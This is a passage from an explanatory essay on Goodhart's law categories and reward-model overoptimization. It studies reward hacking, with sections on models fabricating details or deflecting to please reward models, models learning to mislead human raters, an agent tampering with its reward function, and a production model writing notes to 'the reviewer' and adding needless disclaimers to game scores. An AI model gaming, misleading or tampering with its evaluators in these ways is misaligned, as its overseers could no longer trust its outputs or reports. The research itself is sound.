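| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 81% | 512 |
| A different network design | 78% | 65,536 |

The 91 percent attack got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then prevented it from recapturing. Only the other three attacks used variations of the ring, which humans see as similar and can easily defend against.

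Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack. A program trained through the nine rounds won nearly all of its games against the attackers it had trained against. But one new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's training compute, won 81 percent of its games against the defender. Its win rate fell to 4 percent when the defender searched 4,096 positions.

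An attacker who exploits a blind spot in the Go program KataGo can, at worst, make it lose the game. The cost of a similar blind spot in a trading program would depend on how much money the program controlled.

### Secrecy, opposition and limited access

A regulator can try to keep the proxy secret. Hardt and colleagues say this "is not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. If a secret cutoff is a whole number between 1 and 1,000, someone who can submit test applications can find it in ten tries by halving the range each time. Random variation in the score makes this harder. *Manipulative Consumers* (Richter and Roketskiy, 2023) cites a result by Ian Ball that randomizing the data inhibits manipulation because people can't tell exactly what to aim for. The noise also makes honest scores less accurate, so the regulator accepts more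 regression to the mean in exchange for less gaming.

Another option is to have an equally capable defender look for exploits first. Whether this works depends on how many different exploits exist. Suppose one plan in 100,000 is bad. If all the bad plans use the same exploit, a defender who tries a million plans will almost certainly find it and can block it. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 different exploits, the defender will find and block only about ten. An attacker who then tries a million plans will still succeed 99.995 percent of the time.

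KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it always had an opponent of equal skill. An idealized version of this process would converge to a strategy that nobody can exploit. In practice, neither side used the ring attack enough for KataGo to learn a defense. Searching ten million positions per move instead of 4,096 cut the original ring attack's win rate against KataGo from 97 percent to 72 percent, but a search of that size takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

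Attackers do worse if they can't practice on their target. When Wang and colleagues tried their ring attacker on two other superhuman programs it had never played, it won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, didn't need this access. He learned the ring strategy from game records and won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

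In the earlier example, limiting an agent to 1,000 tries keeps the risk near 1 percent only if the agent searches at random and can't practice elsewhere. A regulator can also restrict what an accepted plan can do. For example, a $100 spending limit caps the money an agent can waste at $100, however skilled the agent is and however badly the proxy fails. This protection lasts only while the agent can't persuade or trick someone into raising the limit.

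## Cases that fit more than one mechanism

The ring attack on KataGo was adversarial because an opponent searched for it. It also worked by leading the program into positions that its training had hardly covered, which makes it look extremal. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the four kinds of failure "often occur together". Tests can separate them, but in hard cases the results can conflict with the labels researchers use, and changing the label can change whether the same loss counts as bounded.

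### Telling the mechanisms apart

Each test changes one thing about the situation and checks whether the failure is still there.

| Kind of failure | What to change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Only choose among existing options, without altering them | The failure disappears |
| Extremal | Give U and V a joint normal distribution with no edges | The failure disappears |
| Regressional | Give U and V a joint normal distribution with no edges | The failure remains |
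| Adversarial | Remove every other agent's interest in the proxy | The failure disappears |

The joint normal test works because expected V in a joint normal distribution is a linear function of the score, so the trend among ordinary options also holds for extreme ones. In Garrabrant's disk example, options that score 4.9 have an average V of 0.88, but would average 3.92 without the edge. The difference of 3.04 is the extremal loss, and the remaining 0.98 between 3.92 and the score is the regressional loss.

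Someone who only selects can still be misled by a mistaken causal diagram, but the failure is no longer causal. Manheim and Garrabrant consider a regulator who thinks the proxy and goal are directly linked when they only share a cause C. In the earlier example of two tests with a shared cause, the top scorer of 1,000 pupils has an expected V of 2.29. If every pupil happens to have an average C, the scores differ only by noise and the top scorer's expected V is 0. Manheim and Garrabrant say this resembles extremal failure, because the relationship the regulator relied on no longer holds among these pupils.

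"Blue zones", regions whose inhabitants supposedly live exceptionally long, illustrate the adversarial test. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (Mateusz Bagiński, 2025, based on ideas by Justin Shovelain) cites evidence that many of the reported centenarians resulted from poor record keeping, which also allowed fraud. Suppose a million people include 100 real centenarians, and careless clerks record one in 5,000 of the others as centenarians. Two-thirds of the recorded centenarians are then false, and the failure is regressional. If families instead hide deaths to keep collecting pensions, the failure is adversarial. A larger pension would give families more reason to lie but wouldn't make the clerks more careless.

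### A rare glitch found by search

In the earlier example of a million candidates, a glitch adds 1,000 points to the scores of 1,000 random candidates. The top 1 percent have an average V of 2.43, but the top 0.1 percent have an average of 0.

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa treat any error that is independent of the goal as regressional, even if it has a heavy tail, so the glitch is regressional by their standard. Under the joint normal test, however, the collapse from 2.43 to 0 is extremal. In a joint normal distribution with the same means, variances and correlation, V would average 0.08 in the top 1 percent and 0.11 in the top 0.1 percent. The proxy would be nearly useless, but stricter selection would never lower the average V.

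Manheim and Garrabrant classify such cases by what the regulator expected. When a proxy has an additional cause that the regulator overlooked, the failure is regressional if that cause varies in the way he assumed the error would. If it varies differently, his model was insufficient and the failure is extremal. For example, if the overlooked cause produces rare glitches, the same candidates and scores count as a regressional failure for a regulator who expected such glitches and an extremal failure for one who expected normal noise.

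### A blind spot found by training

Suppose a reward model overrates answers that contain a certain phrase. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a language model's weights to raise the score, until the language model puts the phrase in every answer. The language model has no representation of the reward model or of being scored.

This failure isn't causal if the starting model sometimes used the phrase, because choosing the best of enough sampled answers would find it too. It doesn't seem adversarial either, because the trained model will keep using the phrase after the developers correct the reward model, even though the phrase no longer raises the reward. An agent that understood the evaluator and had its own goal W would look for another exploit. Gradient descent might also find one if training resumed, but it has no goal W that competes with V. The failure is therefore extremal, at least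 by the original definitions.

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar reach a similar result in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019). They sort AI safety problems into the four kinds, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton later did for the effects of training against a reward model. One of their cases is a boat-racing program that circles endlessly to hit the same reward blocks instead of following the track. They call this extremal because the reward matched what the designers wanted only in ordinary racing. They call deceptive alignment adversarial. In that case, a trained system pursues a goal of its own and behaves well during training to protect it.

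Tampering is a causal Goodhart failure in their scheme. In a game called Rocks & Diamonds, the goal is to deliver diamonds, but the agent can alter its reward function so that rocks count too. Its reward then rises without it delivering any more diamonds.

The blind spot can do serious harm even without an adversary. If training can reach the most overrated answer, V can fall as far as it would if an adversary had found that answer. An adversary who wanted a low V would be more likely to look for the worst of several equally high-scoring answers, whereas gradient descent doesn't select among them.

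### An adversary that builds extreme options

In the earlier example, the goal is V = u − u²/20 and the scores u have an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. About one option in 2 × 10¹⁷ scores 40 or more, so a regulator who only selects from existing options will practically never see one. An agent that can build options may construct one that scores 40, which makes V = −40.

This loss passes both the adversarial and the extremal test, because it disappears if the agent has no interest in the score and also if V keeps rising along a straight line. Manheim and Garrabrant expect such overlaps because, in their account, an adversary can do damage by creating extremal effects, worsening regression to the mean, or intervening on a cause. Krakovna and Kumar likewise couldn't give adversarial failure a single place in their scheme, because an adversary can exploit any difference between proxy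 and goal.

One reader of Garrabrant's original proposal imagined a basketball coach who persuades rival teams to put their players in high heels. The rivals suffer a causal failure, since heels add height without adding ability, and an adversarial one, since the coach arranged it. Both labels apply because "causal" describes how the proxy failed and "adversarial" describes who was responsible.

### Objections to the four categories

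In October 2019, the forum user Grue_Slinky listed three objections to the taxonomy: "adversarial" is too broad, regressional failure isn't what Goodhart's law is about, and three kinds have statistical definitions while the fourth is about agents. Grue_Slinky then reconsidered each objection in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*.

Grue_Slinky largely stands by the objection to counting "regressional" as a kind of Goodhart failure. If average ability rises with height across the whole range, then height was already an imperfect measure of ability, and selecting players by height doesn't make it a worse one. Grue_Slinky would prefer to reserve the term "Goodhart" for failures beyond the "irreducible error" that any imperfect correlation produces.

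This argument is good when the errors are normal and independent of the goal, because a higher U then keeps predicting a higher V. But when independent errors are heavy-tailed, stricter selection can eliminate nearly all of the gain in V. The relationship between U and V then collapses under pressure, as Goodhart originally described. Grue_Slinky's definition would therefore exclude the mildest regressional cases and keep the severe ones, so anyone who adopted it could no longer cite the normal model to call regressional failure the benign kind.

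Grue_Slinky ended up keeping the broad "adversarial" category but wanted to subdivide it. One distinction is between incentives that reward the wrong outcome most and incentives that reward the right outcome most but still push people the wrong way over some range. Suppose a government taxes all of a person's income at 10 percent if they earn up to $100,000 and at 15 percent if they earn more. Someone who earns $100,000 keeps $90,000, and someone above the threshold has to earn about $105,900 to keep as much. People just below the threshold will avoid small raises, even though a large raise would still leave them with more. Grue_Slinky also suggested a separate group for corrupted information, such as when executives whose bonuses depend on reported earnings inflate the reports.

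David Manheim commented under the post that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right, adversarial cases don't require a separate theory of how proxies fail. But an estimate of the harm must still account for what the other agent can do, because that agent may find options the regulator would never have found alone.

Grue_Slinky objected that categories defined in different terms are hard to prove mutually exclusive and exhaustive, but has mostly dropped the objection. The adversary that builds extreme options fits more than one category, so the categories aren't exclusive, but they can still be useful as separate questions about one event.

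### Structure, function and randomness

Shovelain and Bagiński propose a different typology, based on causal diagrams. Someone intervenes on one variable to change a target (V) and then reads the result from a measure (U). That person can be wrong about three parts of the diagram:

- **Structure:** which variables affect which. Drug developers targeted the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's disease, but the plaques may be only a symptom.
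- **Function:** how strongly, and in which direction, one variable affects another. Doctors used to advise parents to keep small children away from allergens, which turned out to make allergies more likely.
- **Randomness:** how the chance influences vary. A planner who expects light-tailed accident severities will prepare too little for the worst accidents if the tail is actually heavy.

They also distinguish three reasons for each error: the person may have learned the wrong diagram, the world may have changed since, or the intervention itself may have made the diagram wrong. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2025) supports the concern about structure, concluding that a system that learns from causally related data without accounting for the causal structure can end up with a proxy misaligned with the goal.

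Shovelain and Bagiński redescribe causal failure as an error of structure, extremal failure as an error of function, and adversarial failure as a case in which the world has changed between learning and acting. Their account of regressional failure is less convincing. They say it occurs when an intervention affects the measure directly as well as through the target, but it can also occur when nobody intervenes on the measure, as when a scout picks tall players.

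They also define a Goodhart failure more narrowly than Manheim and Garrabrant do. The result has to disappoint, and the person has to see afterward that a different action would have been better. With normally distributed, equally reliable scores, someone who learns about the noise would still choose the top scorer, so this case isn't a Goodhart failure by their definition. That conclusion agrees with Grue_Slinky's objection.

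The definitions also conflict over windmills that slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a causal failure even if the builder's model was correct beforehand. Shovelain and Bagiński attribute every Goodhart problem to some misunderstanding, which here would be the builder's failure to foresee that the wind would slow. If the builder did foresee it, the old wind model would still stop working, so Manheim and Garrabrant would still call it a failure. Shovelain and Bagiński would not, because the builder wouldn't regret the decision.

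Their typology helps find the mistake. It makes the shape of the errors a separate thing to check, and it includes a warning that apparent noise may be the work of an adversary. But like the four kinds, it doesn't determine the size of the loss. For example, omitting a term from an equation is an error of function whether it changes the prediction a little or a lot.

### One event, several verdicts

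Krakovna and Kumar distinguish regressional from extremal failure in an unusual way. They call a failure regressional if even the best proxy in the designer's chosen formalism would differ from the goal, and extremal if the designer failed to write that best proxy. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a vase because its reward ignores vases. If the robot's description of the world doesn't include vases, no reward written in those terms could have protected them, and the failure is regressional. If the description does include vases and the designer forgot to include them in the reward, the failure is extremal. The loss is the same in both cases. Krakovna and Kumar themselves doubt this distinction, since a badly chosen formalism could also cause extremal failures.

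A definition can also determine in advance whether a kind of failure can do net harm on average. In the comments on their essay, Thomas and Kwa explain that they left out cases where V falls to minus infinity because they wanted to study regressional failure, and this led them to assume that the error is independent of the goal. Independence rules out expected net harm. If "regressional" means "independent", any case with expected net harm has to be classified as another kind of failure.

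The glitch among a million candidates shows how much the label leaves open. Small changes to the example produce very different results:

| Who receives the glitch | V of the top scorer |
|---|---|
| 1,000 random candidates, 1,000 points each | 3.24 |
| 1,000 random candidates, with heavy-tailed bonuses of at least 1,000 points | About 0 |
| The 1,000 worst candidates, 1,000 points each | −3.09 |
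| One plan built by a hostile agent, 1,000 points | As low as −995 |

In the second row, the heavy tail removes the gain because the size of the bonus now decides the winner. In the third row, the harm comes from the dependence between the glitch and the goal. In any of the first three cases, someone who checked 100 random candidates would have about a 90 percent chance of finding no glitch, and then couldn't tell which case it was.

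The loss in the last row depends on what the agent can do. With a bonus of 1,000 points, a plan with a V of −995 still narrowly outscores the best honest candidate, but the loss can get that large only if such a plan is possible. If the goal's range ends at −50, or if the agent can't build anything worse than that, V can't fall below −50, whether people call the failure adversarial, causal or extremal.

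## Which mechanism dominates when a model is trained against a learned reward

A reward model's errors can be very hard to spot in advance. But researchers can measure the harm from training against the model if they use a gold reward as a stand-in for the goal, and several have used such measurements to argue about which kind of Goodhart failure is responsible.

### A gold reward that peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the founding experiment at OpenAI and reported it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT, the company's instruction-following model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimized a language model against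 each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They scaled the gold reward so that the starting model's answers had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the average gold reward V:

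- best-of-n: V = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and vary with the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and the curve then predicted the gold reward well up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve looks like this:

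| Samples n | KL divergence (nats) | Average gold reward V |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 (the peak) |
| 60,000 | 10 | 1.16 |
| 2 × 10¹¹ | 25 | 0 |
| 7 × 10⁴³ | 100 | −10 |

The best of 60,000 samples has lost only 7 percent of the peak gain, and it would take about 200 billion samples to lose all of it. In general, the best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 7.4 times. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, so the same KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in both methods.

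### How Gao and colleagues divide up the curve

Gao and colleagues link the linear term α to regressional failure, which fits the normal model with independent errors. In that model, the top scorer's expected V and its expected lead on the proxy are both proportional to mₙ, the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The ratio of mₙ to d, the square root of the KL divergence, hardly changes with n. It is 1.30 for n = 10, 1.32 for n = 100 and 1.35 for n = 60,000. Regression to the mean alone would therefore make both the proxy and the goal rise almost linearly with d, with the goal rising more slowly. The measured proxy rewards were roughly linear in d, and Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional failure.

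Normal, independent noise can't make the gold reward fall, so something else must cause the decline that β measures. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that the cause is mostly extremal failure. As optimization changes the answers, they become less like those in the reward model's training data, and its scores become less reliable. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length stops helping. β decreased smoothly as the reward models got larger, which the paper interprets as a gain in robustness.

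They expect causal failure to look like regressional failure in these data. Suppose informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Training against that model could plausibly pad answers without improving them. But selecting a long answer from a fixed sample does raise expected quality, because a long answer there is more likely to be informative, just as choosing the top scorer did in the example of two tests with a shared cause.

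Gao and colleagues leave out adversarial failure because they think their models couldn't manipulate the reward model. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

These assignments are interpretations of two fitted numbers, because the experiment didn't vary each mechanism separately. A straight line in d is weak evidence of independent noise, since jointly normal errors that depend on the goal also produce one. Part of the gap in slopes could therefore come from a systematic bias, such as overrating confident answers, that scoring the same answers again wouldn't remove.

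### Does the curve show an unbounded loss?

Gao and colleagues write that the β term "in the limit of optimization, results in an unbounded loss of utility." That is true of the formula, but their best-of-n data stop at about 10 nats. In an example like the one above, most of the gain typically remains at that point.

The best-of-n formula also can't hold indefinitely. If the gold reward is normally distributed under the starting model, with a standard deviation of 1, then V can't fall below −√2·d, by the KL bound for a light-tailed goal. The fitted curve eventually falls faster, in proportion to d². With α = 1 and β = 0.2, it crosses the bound at about 146 nats and predicts impossible losses after that. And since a language model can produce only finitely many texts of limited length, best-of-n eventually just picks the text with the highest proxy score. V then stops changing, possibly at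 a terrible value, which the curve can't predict.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that when the true reward is bounded, its expected value under best-of-n can follow only four shapes as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the rise and fall as "inevitable" for a broad class of methods, but the theorem also allows the other three shapes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example without any decline, in which a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward still ranks all answers correctly, however large the constant is.

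The theorem is too broad. In the example of a million candidates with 1,000 random glitches, the expected V falls from about 2.3 for the best of 100 random draws to 0.9 for the best of 3,000, then rises to 2.5 for the best of 100,000, so the curve turns twice. The theorem holds if the average V at each proxy score changes direction at most once as the score rises. Unless that condition is known to hold, nobody can tell from a measured decline in V whether it will continue.

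### Light tails and a remaining puzzle

Independent errors with heavy tails could also explain the decline, because they make V rise and then return to its starting value without any extremal failure. Kwa and colleagues looked for such tails in two open reward models, the 7-billion-parameter Starling and one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia.

Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normal, and so were the Pythia-based model's scores for strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous, because an outlier suggested a heavy tail but a standard estimator of tail weight was consistent with a light one. Zhang and colleagues also report that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and had to create heavy-tailed rewards artificially for their experiments.

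This is decent evidence about common texts but not about rare ones. A sample of 16,000 could easily miss any kind of text that occurs less than once in about 5,000, and training can make such texts common. Kwa and colleagues partly made up for this with an automated search, which found no extreme scores. A light-tailed score also doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed, because a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed goal could cancel out, though Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely.

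If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, the theory predicts that V will keep rising, but it fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors were not independent of the goal, since answers with large errors may have features that make them worse. As alternatives, they mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors that the open models lack, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

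Dependence is enough to produce the whole curve, as an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows. A model has three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy's errors are small and can't have a heavy tail, and its correlation with quality is 0.88. But the proxy overrates only the bad answer. Average quality is 0.74 for a random answer, rises to 0.84 for the best of 4 by proxy score, and is below 0.74 for the best of 19. For the best of 100 it is 0.47, and it can't fall below 0.4.

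One could call this an extremal failure, because the trend among common answers breaks down for a rare one, or a failure of independence, because the worst answer has the largest positive error. Gao and colleagues use the first description for their curve, and Kwa and colleagues use the second. The two descriptions are compatible with each other, but not with attributing the decline to random noise.

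### What trained models learn to do

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, examined which errors training exploits. They trained Qwen and Llama language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters against a Qwen reward model and a Llama reward model that were equally accurate. Their gold reward was the average of two larger reward models. When they put the proxy and gold rewards on a common scale, 41 to 66 percent of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward.

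The gold reward leveled off, ending between 0.00 and 0.10 standard deviations below its peak and well above its starting value, so the shortfall kept growing while net harm stayed at zero. In one run, the gold reward peaked at step 370 of 600, and nearly all the proxy gain after that came without a matching gain in gold reward. The gold reward didn't rise and then fall under best-of-n selection either, at least up to n = 256.

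Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty they used in training. A run with a looser penalty lost more, 0.067 standard deviations compared with at most 0.007 under two stricter penalties. But the KL bound can't be the whole explanation. The models ended up 112 to 261 nats from where they started, and for a normally distributed goal the bound would allow losses of roughly 15 to 23 standard deviations at those distances. Part of the reason must be that the reward models didn't give higher scores to much worse answers in the region that training reached. The proxy reward was still rising steadily, so the plateau might still have become a decline with longer training.

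The most striking results come from questions about studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, where an honest model should say that it can't verify them. Wang and colleagues also asked ordinary factual questions. The table shows how often each model invented details about the nonexistent things and how often it gave no answer to the ordinary questions:

| Language model | Reward model in training | Invents details | Gives no answer |
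|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (starting model) | 83% | 10% |
| Llama | None (starting model) | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen reward model scored answers higher when they gave specific details confidently, so models trained against it made things up. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent, and models trained against it typically explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it.

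The Qwen reward model's error was visible before training. On the starting models' own answers, it scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, while the gold reward scored them about one standard deviation below it. This isn't extremal failure in the strict sense, because fabrication was already common. The Llama reward model initially gave the Qwen model no bonus for fabrication or deflection. It favored deflection by about half a standard deviation only after training had changed the answers, so a check before training would have missed that preference.

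Optimization increases a bad behavior only if the proxy scores it above the alternatives, so a reward model can fail to penalize a serious fault without making it more common. Both reward models gave answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion about the same score as other answers, though the gold reward for those answers was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Training against these reward models didn't make the trained models more likely to follow such suggestions.

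### Length and other spurious features

Wang and colleagues estimate that longer answers account for 14 to 30 percent of the unmatched gain. In the most extreme case, the average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens. The gold reward rose slightly with length for the Qwen language models and fell for the Llama ones, so the extra length wasn't always padding. Formatting, such as headings and bullet points, accounts for 35 percent of the unmatched gain when the language model and reward model are both Qwen, but at most 4 percent under the Llama reward model. The length and formatting shares overlap, so they can't be added.

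Some researchers treat surface features such as length and confident tone as evidence that reward hacking is mainly a causal failure. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that training changes these features, which raises the reward model's estimate without affecting true preference. He supports this with a causal diagram, not an experiment.

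*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song et al., 2025) tested a related idea on reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. One model gave 0.973 to a step that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. Song and colleagues suspected that annotators had favored certain styles regardless of logic. They found internal features of the reward model that were more active on bad steps with high scores, then averaged the score over the cases where a feature was present and where it was absent. This improved accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, while altering random features had little effect.

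Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, change the training data instead. They have a language model rewrite answers to be better or worse in one respect that matters, such as factual accuracy. They also match two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie, so that the reward model learns to ignore differences in style. Accuracy on a standard test of reward models rose by up to 5.4 percent, and the advantage in best-of-n selection persisted as n grew.

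These methods correct real errors that the reward model learned from confounded labels, and "causal" here describes how those errors arose. In Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, a causal failure requires an intervention. Both papers improved results in systems that only select among sampled answers or steps, so their success doesn't make the failure causal in that sense.

If intervention were the main problem, reinforcement learning should waste more of its proxy gain than best-of-n does. Wang and colleagues compared the two at 4 nats, and reinforcement learning wasted less in three of four pairings of language model and reward model. But 4 nats is a short distance for reinforcement learning, and an effect of intervention may appear with longer training. In the all-Qwen pairing, formatting began to receive unmatched reward only later in training, and never did under best-of-n.

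Removing one spurious feature can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and added a penalty for long answers. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimization moved from length to confidence, which they call bias substitution. Shorter answers might also have hurt accuracy directly, by leaving the model less room to work out a response.

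A fixed test set can't detect this problem reliably. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction to a reward model can succeed with one starting model and do harm with another, even when all test-set scores, including those that use the true reward, are identical. The difference appears only in the answers the models give after optimization. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. When they re-examined one that had cut the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04, they found that four of the five reward models favored shorter answers to the same prompt.

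### Retraining the reward model on new answers

If the decline is extremal, collecting new labels where the language model has moved should postpone it. Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to predict that dividing a distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the gold reward by βd·log k. The linear term would stay the same, so retraining wouldn't reduce regressional failure. The prediction assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up to d.

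In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a small language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward. In the first round, the gold reward became negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive at large distances, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. The formula predicts a slowdown at a fixed distance, since going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

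Wolf and colleagues got the best results by keeping all the earlier labels and restarting the language model from its original state each round. Training reward models on only the latest labels, with the same amount of data as in the first round, also prevented the collapse, so extra data wasn't necessary. The new labels helped because of which answers they covered. Random noise wouldn't explain that, so this is the best evidence here that the decline is extremal.

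Continuing training from the previous round's language model worked badly. After the model overoptimized in the second round, it didn't recover, even with a new reward model. Gao and colleagues assume this kind of continued training, so their prediction may overstate how much new labels can repair.

The gap that opens before any decline is harder to attribute. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, formatting, length and a few other simple habits account for up to half of it, and fabrication and deflection account for some more. The rest could be noise or unidentified systematic errors. More training data reduces it in either case. For the best of 64 samples, the unmatched share of the proxy gain fell from 42 percent with 5,000 training pairs to 17 percent with 80,000. The linear term therefore shouldn't count as a measurement of harmless regression to the mean.

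These experiments give no clear evidence of adversarial failure. Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimized no more than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Wang and colleagues searched their models' outputs for text addressed to the grader and found none. But all these models were small by current standards, and they could affect their evaluator only through the answers it scored.

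## What changes when the trained model can influence its evaluator

Gao and colleagues warned that their overoptimization curves may no longer hold once models can manipulate the proxy. By 2026, models in training could manipulate automatic tests. It is less clear whether they manipulate the people who rate them. The harm from a single exploit ranges from an undone task to a break-in at another company.

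### Reward models, people and automatic tests

As long as a learned reward model stays fixed, a language model can find its errors but can't add new ones. A persuasive answer can change human raters' judgments. An automatic test, such as a program that checks whether code gives the right output, usually isn't learned. A model may be able to alter the test, or it may write code that works only for the cases the test covers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* similarly distinguishes exploiting an evaluator's blind spots from exploiting the tools, logs and tests around it.

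Some earlier results, such as limits on distance from the reference distribution, apply to all three evaluators because they depend on how far the model's behavior has moved, not on what scores it. Other results don't transfer from one evaluator to another. For example, a light-tailed sample of a reward model's scores is no evidence about a test suite, because an altered test can pass any output.

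Fixed reward models still have large errors. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers, one good and one built to exploit a weakness. On average, each model preferred the good answer in 68 to 84 percent of pairs. One model preferred it in only 21 percent of pairs where the bad answer had its expressions of uncertainty removed. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of exploit.

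### Answers that convince without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model trained on either ratings for that task or general preferences. They trained a second model of about the same size to write programs and rewarded it if a program passed the two easiest tests. Then 45 people judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program.

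People approved more answers after training, but correctness barely changed. The table also shows how often they accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Reward in training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for the passage task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
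| General reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last row shows that behavior learned from one evaluator can mislead another. That model was never trained on human ratings, yet its incorrect programs became harder for people to spot. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's outputs were correct more often and misled people far less often.

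The passage results probably exaggerate what happens in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found what they consider major bugs. The language model received only the first 482 tokens of passages that average about 5,000, so it usually lacked the information needed to answer correctly. The reward model received no passage, so it couldn't check the answers. Chandna and colleagues restored the missing text and reran the experiment with the general reward model and a newer language model. True accuracy then rose along with the proxy. When they removed the text again, accuracy was lower but still didn't fall during training, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They didn't repeat the human study.

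Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common, and that a reward model without the passage simulates a rater who has no time to read it. Such raters exist, and the result is consistent with Wang, Du and colleagues' finding that models invented details after training against reward models that couldn't check facts. The experiment is decent evidence that models learn to convince evaluators who can't check their answers, but poor evidence of how often this happens when evaluators can check them.

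### Cheating in production training

In writing on AI agents, "reward hacking" usually means that a model earns reward without doing the task as intended, whether or not V ends up below its baseline. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview because of such behavior. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also begun adding excessive disclaimers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty.

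*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments (simulated tasks with their scoring rules) for about a month. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems that included exploitable scoring, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer.

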